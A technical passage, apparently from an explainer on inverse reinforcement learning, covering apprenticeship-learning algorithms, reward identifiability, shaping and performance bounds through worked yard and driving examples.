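| Nasty | Collision | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Nasty | Middle lane | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Right lane nice | Right lane | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Right lane nice | Right verge | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| Right lane nasty | Collision | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Right lane nasty | Right verge | 70.6% | 73.3% |
| Middle lane | Middle lane | 100% | 100% |
| Middle lane | Collision | 6.0% | 5.4% |

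Most of the figures match to within a few percentage points. The exception is the nasty driver's choice of lane, although the learned policy hits cars slightly more often than the demonstrator did. The weights also fit the driving styles. For the middle-lane driver, the weight is 0.81 on the middle lane and 0.009 on collisions, as expected of a driver who neither seeks nor avoids collisions.

Because the policies were selected by inspection, these results show only that at least one of the policies the loop produced was a good imitation, and that a person who knew the intended style could find it. The final round's weights might not have produced one.

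### The loop as a game

Matching the expert also means matching the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is two-sided, so the learner does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. They recast the problem as a game between two players. One picks a policy, or a mixture of policies, and wants to beat the expert by as much as possible. The other picks the weights and wants the opposite. The value of the game is

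v* = max over mixtures π of min over weights α of (α·μ(π) − α·μ_E)

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The game is zero-sum, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever player moves first. If the weights are chosen first, the other player can respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. So v* can't be negative, and some mixture of policies does at least as well as the expert under every permitted reward.

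The game has one column for every possible policy, far too many for an ordinary solver. Syed and Schapire use multiplicative weights, a method for playing large games round by round. Their algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds T:

1. Start with equal weights on all d features.
2. Find a policy that is optimal or nearly so under the current weights, and estimate its feature expectations.
3. Multiply each weight by β^g, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln d / T)) and g = ((1 − γ)(the policy's total for that feature − the expert's) + 2)/4.
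4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and go back to step 2.
5. After T rounds, return a mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability.

Since β is below 1, a feature loses weight when the policy collects more of it than the expert does, and gains relative weight when the policy collects less. The next policy then has to do better on the features where the last one fell short. The algorithm doesn't need to store earlier policies to fit the weights, because the current weights contain the product of all past adjustments. Carrying these adjustments forward prevents the endless alternation that occurs when the weights are based only on the latest policy.

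The number of rounds grows with ln d in Syed and Schapire's method, where d is the number of features, and with d ln d in Abbeel and Ng's. For 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 11,000 rounds, including an allowance for error in the estimate of the expert. Abbeel and Ng's proof gives about 52,000 when half of ε is set aside for that error. For 1,000 features, the figures are about 28,000 and 5.2 million. Fewer rounds also mean fewer policies in the final mixture.

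Syed and Schapire compared the game algorithm with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator whose three features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. When the expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second, the projection algorithm matched both the speed and the collision rate, while the game algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. When the expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road, the projection algorithm copied all three behaviors, while the game algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

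The algorithm produced the same behavior with no expert, which is simulated by setting the expert's feature expectations to zero. The bad expert's demonstration therefore seems to have contributed little, and the good driving came from the signs the designer had built into the features. If the designer adds the negative of every feature, v* becomes zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

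### A linear programme without a loop

Syed and colleagues later removed the loop altogether. Their programme searches over occupancy measures instead of a list of policies. An occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Each feature's expected total is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the game becomes a single linear programme:

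maximise B subject to

- B ≤ (the total of feature i under x) − (the expert's total of feature i), for every feature i
- Σ_a x(s, a) = p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The equation for each state s sets the number of visits to s equal to the starts there, given by p_0(s), plus the transitions into s. Syed and colleagues show that every x satisfying these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking a in s. The constraints therefore describe all policies at once, so there is no need to look for counterexamples.

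The same fact makes it possible to convert any mixture, including Abbeel and Ng's, into a single policy that has the same value and involves no random choice of policy at the start. The conversion averages the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture and divides in the same way.

The programme returns a policy, not a reward, but most solvers also report a multiplier for each constraint. By linear programming duality, the multipliers for the feature constraints are the weights the opposing player would choose. If B is zero, the expert is optimal under these weights.

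Syed and colleagues timed the linear programme against the game algorithm on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. Each time is the average number of seconds, over ten trials, that a method took to find a policy worth at least 95 per cent of the expert's. The game algorithm planned with policy iteration, the faster of two standard planners, except in the last column, where it used a linear programme.

| Grid | Features | Single linear programme | Game algorithm | Game algorithm with linear-programme planner |
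|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 47 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 31 | 85 | 3,652 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 589 | 1,470 | 29,989 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 8.6 | 35 | 792 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 11 | 1,402 | 1,128 |

The single programme was always the fastest, but its advantage depended mainly on the number of features. On the largest grid it was only 2.5 times as fast as the game algorithm with policy iteration. With 2,304 features it was about 126 times as fast, because the game algorithm has to evaluate every feature separately in every round. The programme needs the full table of transition probabilities and has one unknown for each pair of state and action, which makes 262,144 unknowns on the largest grid. It can't be used directly when states are continuous or when the only model of the environment is a simulator.

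It also did worse when the expert was far from optimal. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues designed three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They drew 10,000 random sets of true weights and averaged each policy's value over them.

| Expert optimal for | Expert's value | Single linear programme | Game algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
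| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat the expert, as their shared guarantee allows, but the linear programme gained much less because B depends only on the feature with the smallest gain. No policy can go faster than an expert who always drives at top speed, so B can't rise above zero, and a policy that avoids every collision scores no better than one that crashes as often as the expert. Syed and colleagues describe this as failing to break ties well among policies that are all better than the expert's.

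### When to stop

The Gradient describes Ng and Russell's loop as simply ending after a large number of iterations. In the yard example, stopping after a fixed number of rounds can give an arbitrary answer. At weights of (0, −1, −1), the long road ties for best, so the planner may return it. Adding a second copy of the long road moves the road weight to −0.5, as in the earlier table of duplicates. The grass route ties at that weight, and adding a second copy of it moves the road weight back to 0. If the planner breaks every tie this way, the road weight alternates between −0.5 and 0 forever, and the answer depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

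A better rule for the summed objective is to stop when the planner's policy scores no higher than the expert under the current weights. This rule would have ended the loop the first time it reached (0, −1, −1). If the planner is reliable, stopping this way shows that the weights are consistent with the expert's choice, but many other weights may be consistent too.

Abbeel and Ng's rule, t ≤ ε, can fail to stop the loop when the expert's feature expectations are estimated from data. Suppose an observer watches the expert cross the yard ten times and misses one road step. The estimated average is then 5.9 road steps with no grass or puddles, which no mixture of the four routes can achieve. The closest mixture is 0.033 away, so the loop would never stop with ε = 0.03 but could with ε = 0.05. Abbeel and Ng address this in their full proof by showing convergence to a small ball around the estimate.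 In practice, ε has to be larger than the likely error in the expert's estimated feature expectations.

### When the planner misses a counterexample

All these rules rely on the planner. If the planner misses a policy that beats the expert, the loop can stop on weights it should have rejected.

Syed and Schapire's guarantee accounts for errors in planning and in estimating feature expectations. If each policy from the planner falls short of the best by up to ε_P under the current weights, the learned policy's guaranteed value falls by ε_P, so a slightly imperfect planner weakens the guarantee only slightly. An error of ε_F in the estimated feature expectations of the planner's policies lowers the guaranteed value by a further 2ε_F.

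The reward has no such protection. In the first round in the yard, the weights are 1 for road and −1 for grass. Suppose the planner searches only routes of up to eight steps. It then misses the long road and returns the expert's route, which has a total reward of 6. The learned policy matches the expert, so the loop stops with a reward that increases with every road step. A better planner given this reward would send the robot along the longest road it can find. A planner that is just good enough to reproduce the demonstration can therefore leave a serious error in the weights undetected.

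Running a different planner on the final weights is a useful check that takes little extra work. If that planner finds a policy that scores higher than the expert's under those weights, the loop should continue.

### Which weights to keep

The projection algorithm's last weights in the yard were all zero because the mixture had reached the expert's point, leaving no direction to follow. Its weights from the round before, (−0.10, −0.58, −0.26), penalize every surface and rank them correctly. Similarly, once the expert's own route is on the max-margin algorithm's list, the smallest margin can't exceed zero, and all weights that make the expert optimal are equally good, including all-zero weights. Both algorithms stop when no permitted reward separates the expert from the policies found so far, so their final weights are often the least informative.

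Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem in their driving results by reporting the weights that generated the selected policy. This pairs each reward with behaviour that someone has looked at. They add, however, that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular weights.

Choosing a reward automatically requires a measure that doesn't favor small weights. The difference in value between the expert's policy and the planner's is a poor measure because it is always zero under the zero reward. The difference in feature expectations is better. With weights (0, −1, −1), if the planner returns the long road, the difference in value is zero but the routes differ by four road steps. This fits Choi and Kim's view that selecting rewards by feature expectations explained most of their worst-case method's advantage.

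All of this matters mainly when the reward has to work in a new environment. If the aim is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, the policy is enough. Slides from the University of Toronto describe an example in which a car learns from demonstrations in one parking lot and then has to navigate another. The weights trade off the curvature and smoothness of the path, the distance to obstacles and the alignment with the lot's main directions. The policies that matched the expert in the old lot are of no use in the new one, where the car has only a map, a starting point and these weights.

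## Testing whether the reward is identified

A reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still be the wrong reward, so a good fit doesn't settle whether the weights are right. What counts as right depends on what they are for:

- A researcher who studies what an animal values wants the exact weights, or at least their ratios.
- An engineer who wants a robot to repeat the expert's behaviour in the same place needs only a reward that produces that behaviour there.
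- An engineer who wants to use the robot somewhere else needs a reward that produces the right behaviour in the new place.

A reward is identified for one of these purposes if the data and assumptions determine it up to changes that don't affect that purpose.

Most early work aimed to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, remark that existing methods inferred weights on features but did not really try to recover the expert's costs. Including Ng and Russell in this criticism is a little unfair, because they also hoped to learn what reward an animal maximises. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly criticises earlier methods for mimicking the expert in the given environments and not aiming at new tasks.

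*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas to explain why mimicking behaviour is often not enough. Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a pattern fitted under the old policy won't predict behaviour under the new one.

### The yard's consistent set

The consistent set contains all the weights under which the expert's policy is optimal. In the yard, it is the part of the box that meets the three conditions found earlier: the penalty for a road step is at least zero, and the penalties for a grass step and a puddle step are each at least twice the road penalty.

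The consistent set fills about 2 per cent of the box. If the road weight is −x, the grass and puddle weights can each lie anywhere from −1 to −2x, which gives a square with sides of 1 − 2x. Integrating its area, (1 − 2x)², from x = 0 to x = 0.5 gives a volume of 1/6, which is 1/48 of the box's volume of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The three conditions stay the same if we swap grass and puddles, so grass is worse than puddles in exactly half of the set and better in the other half. The set includes both (0, −1, 0), which gives puddles no penalty, and (0, 0, −1), which gives grass no penalty. We therefore cannot tell from the demonstration which surface the expert dislikes more.

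In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe the general case. If the observer knows the expert's whole policy and the rewards have upper and lower limits, the set of consistent rewards is a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. If the observer has only trajectories, the set is larger, because a reward is consistent when some choice of actions at the unvisited states makes the completed policy optimal. They describe most earlier methods as rules for picking one point from this set, and the objectives and bounds of the previous sections are rules of this kind.

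### The same rewards in two new yards

Suppose a new yard has two routes of equal length, one with a single grass step and the other with a single puddle step. Under the true weights, the penalty is 0.4 for the puddle and 0.5 for the grass, so the robot should take the puddle route. In a second new yard, the robot can either cross a grass step or take a detour of eight extra road steps. The detour's penalty is 0.8, so the robot should cross the grass.

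The table shows the results of applying some of the weights found earlier to both yards. All of these weights make the expert's route optimal in the original yard. The cosine similarity measures how closely their direction matches that of the true weights.

| Weights (road, grass, puddle) | How obtained | Cosine similarity | Grass or puddle | Grass or detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.5, −0.4) | True weights | 1 | Puddle | Grass |
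| (0, −1, −1) | Summed objective, box | 0.98 | Tie | Detour |
| (0, −0.894, −0.447) | Summed objective, Euclidean | 0.97 | Puddle | Detour |
| (0, −1, 0) | Summed objective, L1 | 0.77 | Puddle | Detour |
| (−0.137, −0.549, −0.824) | Worst-case objective, Euclidean | 0.95 | Grass | Grass |
| (−0.10, −0.58, −0.26) | Projection algorithm, round 6 | 0.97 | Puddle | Grass |

The summed objective's weights put no penalty on road steps, so the robot takes the detour. The worst-case objective's weights avoid this error but send the robot over the grass in the first new yard. Only the projection algorithm's weights produce the correct route in both yards, and the first result is luck because nothing in the demonstration favours puddles over grass.

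Cosine similarity predicts these results poorly. The weights with a similarity of 0.77 lead to the correct choice in the first yard, while those with 0.95 lead to the wrong one. The outcome depends on whether the error lies in a direction that affects choices in the new environment.

Half of the consistent weight vectors, by volume, lead to the wrong choice in the first yard, and about 34 per cent do in the second. The second figure depends on the distribution we assume over the weights. It rises to 45 per cent with a uniform distribution over the vectors whose entries' absolute values sum to 1, so neither number is the probability of an error.

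*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a comparable result for a small test problem with two experts whose discount factors the observer doesn't know. For every pair of discount factors, some reward reproduced both experts' policies. About 40 per cent of those rewards had an error above the chosen limit of 0.5 on new tasks.

### Changes of reward that leave optimal behaviour alone

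Some changes to a reward don't matter in any environment. Earlier examples include multiplying it by a positive number and, if the process never ends, adding a constant to every state's reward.

For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies under all possible actions, transitions and discount factors only if they differ by a positive multiple and a constant. Any non-constant reward can therefore be put into a standard form by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They call the choice among these equivalent rewards representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like a choice between dollars and cents. They also include the zero reward in this category, because it remains consistent with any behaviour in any number of experiments. The remaining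 ambiguity is experimental, meaning that observing the expert in another environment could reduce it.

If the reward can depend on the next state too, there is a third harmless change, called potential-based shaping. Choose any function Υ of the state, called the potential, and add

γΥ(s′) − Υ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The reason is that the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each γΥ(s′) offsets the −Υ(s′) of the following step, and only −Υ(s_0) remains. Every policy's value from the starting state changes by this same amount.

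Shaping can make a reward look very different. For example, suppose that in the two rooms, a step earns a reward of 1 if it starts in A and 0 if it starts in B, with γ = 0.9. The potential is 0 in A and 10 in B.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 |

Staying in A forever is worth 10 under both rewards, and visiting B and then returning to A permanently is worth 9.1 under both, even though the shaped reward appears to favour entering B.

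Shaping stays harmless in a new environment only if the reward is given for the move that actually happens. Suppose a learner rewards the attempted action instead, so that trying to go from A to B earns 10. In the original rooms this makes no difference, because the attempt always succeeds. If the door to B later sticks half the time, the robot earns 10 for every attempt, even failed ones. Its best policy under this learned reward is to keep trying to enter B, and to come straight back whenever it gets in. Under the original reward, that policy is worth 6.9 instead of 10.

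With linear rewards, shaping is a concern only if some nonzero weighted sum of the features is a shaping term, and in the yard none is. Shaping changes the total for all four routes by the same amount, so the weights of such a sum would have to give a margin of zero over every comparison route. A zero margin over the long road requires the road weight to be zero, and zero margins over the other two routes then require the grass and puddle weights to be zero as well.

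If the designer added a feature for progress, equal to the distance to the far side before each step minus the distance after it, the method couldn't learn its weight. All four routes start and finish in the same places, so their total progress is the same. The weight wouldn't affect the choice of route in a new yard if every route there also had the same start and finish, but it would matter if the robot could choose where to stop.

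### The rank test

The progress feature is an example of a general problem. Suppose a direction v in weight space satisfies v·Δ = 0 for the difference vector Δ of every policy the agent could follow. Adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves every margin unchanged, so demonstrations in this environment cannot determine how much of v the true weights contain.

Unlearnable directions can be detected by putting the difference vectors into a matrix, one per row, and computing its rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is smaller than the number of features, there is at least one unlearnable direction. The yard has three features and its three difference vectors have rank 3, so it has no unlearnable directions.

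The redundant count of total steps from the section on features fails the test, with a rank of 3 for four features. The test also finds problems that the feature list doesn't show. Suppose the grass route goes through a gate, and the designer adds a feature that counts gates. In this yard, two grass steps always come with one gate. The difference vectors are now (4, −2, 0, −1), (2, 0, −1, 0) and (−4, 0, 0, 0), and the direction (0, 1, 0, −2) is orthogonal to all of them. The demonstrations therefore don't determine whether the expert is avoiding grass or gates, which matters if the next yard has a lawn with no fence.

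Sampling error slightly perturbs the estimated vectors, so the computed rank will nearly always be full, even when the true rank is not. The singular values are a better test because they measure how far the rows spread in each direction. A direction whose spread is no larger than the likely error is not reliably identified. The comparison policies on the list may also miss directions that other policies would cover. To check a direction v, one can run the planner with v as the weights and then with −v, which gives the highest and lowest attainable values of v·μ. If the two values are equal, comparing policies cannot provide any information about the reward weights along v.

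### From inequalities to equations

Passing the rank test is necessary for finding the weights, but it is not sufficient when the expert is perfectly optimal. The yard passes, yet the set of weights consistent with the expert's behavior still has positive volume. An optimal expert gives only inequalities, in which the expert's route is worth at least as much as another route. If the expert's route is strictly the best, it stays the best under small enough changes to the weights, so watching more crossings can't distinguish the original weights from the changed ones.

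An expert who sometimes makes mistakes gives more information about the reward than one who never does, provided the observer knows how the mistakes depend on the reward. In the usual model, the expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the action choice, which measures how random the choice is. In a problem like the yard, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(value/λ). With the true weights and λ = 0.2, the expert takes its usual route 64.4 per cent of the time, the puddle route 23.7 per cent, the long road 8.7 per cent and the grass route 3.2 per cent.

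The logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities, multiplied by λ, is the difference in value between the routes. This gives three equations:

- long road: −4 × road = 0.2 × log(64.4/8.7) = 0.4
- grass route: 4 × road − 2 × grass = 0.2 × log(64.4/3.2) = 0.6
- puddle route: 2 × road − puddle = 0.2 × log(64.4/23.7) = 0.2

Their only solution is (−0.1, −0.5, −0.4), the true weights. If the observer assumes the wrong λ, all three weights are off by the same factor, so their ratios are still correct. After 1,000 crossings, the standard error of the difference between the grass and puddle weights is about 0.02, compared with a true difference of 0.1. Most of the information about the grass weight comes from the few dozen times the expert steps onto the grass by mistake.

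Three weights need at least three equations, so four routes are the minimum. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* for two players with opposed interests who both choose in this noisy way. If the players have m and n actions, their choice probabilities give m + n − 2 linear equations, and the weights are unique if and only if the rank of those equations equals the number of features.

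For problems with many steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test based on the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. It describes how the expert's feature expectations respond to small changes in the weights. Two weight vectors lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference lies in a direction where this response is zero. These directions are the same for all weights, so the test works at any guess of the weights.

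The strength of the expert's response also affects how to read their result that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories. They measure the error with the Hessian, so errors count for little in directions where the expert responds weakly. If the response is 100 times weaker in one direction than in another, the same bound allows a squared error 100 times larger there, so a weight can be badly estimated even if it is identified in theory.

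### What a noisy expert leaves open

With no features to restrict the reward, even a noisy expert is not enough. Cao and colleagues characterise all the rewards that fit. For an observed policy π and any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π optimal, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the next states that action a can lead to. No other rewards do so. The function v turns out to be the expert's value function, which means that the behaviour determines the reward once one knows the value function but gives no information about the value function itself.

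Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy determines only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns remain.

Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s). This reward fits perfectly but only restates what the expert did, like the earlier reward with one feature per state–action pair.

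Restricting the reward to a few features can remove the freedom in v. Two sets of weights fit the same policy only if their rewards differ by a term of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is a shaping term with the sign of the potential reversed. The weights are therefore unique if no weighted sum of the features has this form, except the one whose weights are all zero. Suppose the reward in the two-room example depends only on the current room. The shaping term must then be the same whichever room comes next, so v has the same value in both rooms and the reward is known up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for rewards that don't depend on the action, extending results by Kim and colleagues (2021) and Fu and colleagues (2018).

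Dvijotham and Todorov found a similar case of uniqueness in 2010. In their model, the system's dynamics without control are known, as is the penalty the expert incurs for changing them. Only the penalty for each state is unknown, and it can be uniquely identified from the expert's policy.

Another way to fix the n unknowns is to add one fact about each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who assume that the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, the observer might know that standing still earns nothing in any state. This supplies n equations, enough to identify the reward exactly, including its constant. However, the additional identification comes entirely from the assumption, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

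Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest reward instead. They let the reward change over time, which adds n unknowns for every time step, and look for a reward that changes as seldom as possible. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and extends an interval backwards until no single reward can explain the policy throughout it, then starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time. Several rewards may share that minimum, and the algorithm picks any one that fits. They also give an approximate method for finding a reward built from as few features as possible when the features themselves are unknown. Both methods favour simple rewards, so they can recover the expert's true reward only if it is simple.

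### Observing the expert in several environments

The most direct remedy is to observe the same expert in other environments. Suppose we can build new yards, and we know that the expert's penalty for a grass step is between 2 and 18 times the penalty for a road step. We offer a choice between one grass step and a detour of ten road steps. The expert takes the grass, so the ratio is at most 10. The expert also chooses the grass over a six-step detour, so the ratio is at most 6, but chooses a four-step detour over the grass, so the ratio is at least 4. Three choices, all of them optimal, have narrowed the range from 2–18 to 4–6.

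Amin and Singh prove that a similar approach works in general. If the observer can choose any transitions for a fixed set of d states, about log(d/ε) environments are enough to find every state's reward to within ε, in the standard form described above. The true reward must not be constant, since every behavior is optimal under a constant reward. Observers rarely have this much control over the environment. Amin and Singh also show that when the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is as good as the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors.

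Cao and colleagues prove that a noisy expert's reward is determined up to a constant if the observer knows the expert's policy under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Suppose two rewards both fit in both settings. Their difference must then be a shaping term in each. The settings are sufficiently different if only constants can be shaping terms in both, which is how *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition. The two rooms satisfy this condition whenever the two discount factors differ.

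These conditions are linear equations, so one can check them with another rank test before collecting any demonstrations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the case of several experts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observing environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer even when part of the reward stays unknown.

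A change in other agents' behaviour has the same effect as a change of environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, use the example of rangers who want to predict where poachers will go. The rangers commit to a patrol policy, and the poachers respond to it. The paper constructs a game in which, if the rangers watch the response to only one patrol policy, no algorithm can guarantee, with a probability above one half, a policy within a certain fixed distance of the best one. This holds whichever policy they use and however long they watch. If the rangers vary their patrols to learn as much as possible, their shortfall shrinks in proportion to d/√K, where d is the number of features and K is the number of interactions. This result applies to single-move games and poachers who choose in the noisy way described above.

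### Measured agreement with true rewards

The few direct measurements of how well Ng and Russell's method recovers a known reward are old, and they fit the theory. Dvijotham and Todorov tested the method on a grid with obstacles and a discount factor of 0.5. They solved the problem for the costs it returned and found a value function "quite different from the correct" one. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because they supplied the exact frequencies with which the optimal policy visits each state, which amounts to unlimited data.

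Their own method, which assumes a known form of randomness, found a value function very similar to the true one, although the data came from an ordinary optimal expert. The cost of its policy was 6 per cent above the optimum on the smallest grid reported and 0.3 per cent above it on the largest. This suggests that the extra assumption can help even when it is only roughly true, but the evidence comes from one type of grid.

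In *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sui and Burdick (2017) measured the correlation between learned and true rewards on 5 by 5 grids, using 25 to 250 trajectories. One corner had a reward of 1 and every other cell had 0, and each cell had its own feature. Their method, which models the expert as noisy, gave a higher correlation than Ng and Russell's linear programming, and only a neural network occasionally did better.

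Correlation is a reasonable measure for comparing rewards on states because positive scaling and added constants don't affect it. Adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, but it changes the cosine similarity of 0.85 that Zhu and colleagues reported for the finite-state algorithm. Neither number shows how a robot would behave in a new environment, as in the example of the two new yards.

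### Checking a recovered reward

A sensible first step is to find the range of each weight over the consistent set. For each weight, one linear programme finds the smallest value and another the largest, subject to the box bound and to α·Δ_j ≥ 0 for every comparison policy. In the yard, the road weight ranges from −0.5 to 0, and the grass and puddle weights range from −1 to 0, so none of the surfaces can have a positive reward. The same method can find the range of a difference between two weights, which is often more useful. The grass weight minus the puddle weight ranges from −1 to 1, so the constraints don't determine which of the two is larger.

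An incomplete list of comparison policies makes these ranges too wide. Without the puddle route, for example, the puddle weight could be anything from −1 to 1. An incomplete list can't make the ranges too narrow, so if it determines a weight's sign, adding policies won't change that sign. When the feature expectations are estimates, the test should allow each margin to fall below zero by the likely error.

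Next, one can change the objective, the bound and the list of comparison policies, and discard any conclusion that changes with them. In the yard example, the order of grass and puddles changes. But agreement across these choices is only weak evidence that a conclusion is correct, since the worst-case objective gave the same wrong ratios under the Euclidean and L1 bounds.

The third check is to sample many rewards from the consistent set, instead of using only the one the method returned, and plan with each of them in a second environment. If they all lead to the same behaviour, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter there. If they lead to different behaviour, that environment is a good place for another demonstration. Seeing the expert cross the yard with a grass route and a puddle route once would halve the consistent set, to 1/96 of the box.

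If no further demonstration is possible, one can still estimate how much the robot might lose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for any policy that someone proposes to use:

1. Assume that the expert takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and c says how reliable the expert is.
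2. Draw a large number of weight vectors at random, favouring those that make the demonstrated actions likely. The absolute values of each vector's weights sum to 1.
3. For each vector, calculate how much less the proposed policy is worth than the best policy.
4. Sort these losses and read off a high percentile, moving up a few places to allow for chance. With 1,000 draws, the 961st smallest loss is an upper limit on the 95th percentile, with 95 per cent confidence.

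The last step assumes the draws are independent. But the sampling method produces each vector by changing the previous one, so in practice one needs more draws than the formula gives.

In the yard with a grass route and a puddle route, we can calculate the percentile exactly if we assume a perfectly optimal expert and start with all weight vectors equally likely. The 95th percentile of the loss is 0.68 for both routes, while the actual loss from choosing the grass is 0.1. The bound is far too high, but it is correctly the same for both routes, since the demonstration gives no reason to prefer either. In the yard with the detour, the bound is 0.67 for the grass and 0.84 for the detour, so it is lower for the grass, which is the right choice.

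Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids of 9 by 9 cells with eight features, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The bound on the 95th percentile exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. It was at least as large as the true loss in 98 per cent of trials. Syed and Schapire's older guarantee, derived in the same way as Abbeel and Ng's, would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound with one.

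A driving experiment shows why it helps to weight rewards by how likely they are. The demonstrator avoided collisions but changed lanes at random. Brown and Niekum compared their bound with a simpler one, the largest difference in any single feature expectation between the demonstrator and the proposed policy.

| Proposed policy | Collisions | Largest feature difference | Brown and Niekum's bound |
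|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The simpler bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator. It allows for a reward that depends only on lanes, even if that reward poorly fits how the demonstrator steered around other cars. Brown and Niekum's bound ranks all three drivers correctly.

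The bound depends on c, which sets how strongly the method assumes that the expert acts optimally. When Brown and Niekum made the expert act at random a fifth of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. With c = 50, the method treated the random actions as deliberate choices, and the bound was often lower than the true loss. The bound covers only rewards that the chosen features can express, so it doesn't account for loss caused by a missing feature.

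## When the features leave out something the expert cares about

If the expert cares about something that no feature measures, the true reward lies outside the span of the features, so no weights can express it. Ng and Russell's linear programme still returns weights without an error, because the box of permitted weights is never empty and the programme therefore always has a best solution. Those weights fit the expert's behaviour as closely as the remaining features allow.

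### The yard without the puddle feature

Suppose the designer of the yard example forgets about puddles and counts only steps on road and grass. A puddle step then adds nothing to either count, so the puddle route has the same counts as a road route of four steps.

| Route | Road | Grass | Expert's counts minus this route's | Margin under weights (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 6 | 0 | | |
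| Grass route | 2 | 2 | (4, −2) | 2 |
| Puddle route | 4 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Long road | 10 | 0 | (−4, 0) | 0 |

The expert now seems to prefer six road steps both to four and to ten. Preferring six to four requires a road weight of at least zero, and preferring six to ten requires one of at most zero, so only a weight of zero fits both. The summed objective gives weights of 0 for road and −1 for grass, and the expert's route ties with two of the three other routes. A robot with this reward avoids grass but is indifferent to how far it walks and how many puddles it goes through.

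If the long road isn't on the list, nothing rules out a positive road weight. Every road weight consistent with the expert's behavior is then zero or positive, so the detour around the puddle looks like a preference for roads.

Matching feature expectations doesn't help either. A robot that takes the puddle route two times out of three and the long road otherwise averages six road steps and no grass, the same as the expert. But under the true weights its average value is −0.87, compared with the expert's −0.6.

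Stuart Armstrong's post *Goal completion* has a more extreme example. A rocket has to dock at a space station, and every turn before docking reduces the reward by 1. Accelerating or braking hard reduces it by another 10, because it makes the passengers uncomfortable, but the learner has features only for time and docking. The expert accelerates gently for six turns and brakes gently for six. A rocket that accelerates and brakes hard can dock in nine turns. A policy that docks in nine turns with probability γ³, and otherwise never docks, has the same feature expectations as the expert. With γ = 0.9, this policy has a 27 per cent chance of never docking. Armstrong notes that demonstrations from random starting positions and speeds don't solve the problem, because a similar mixture can match those too.

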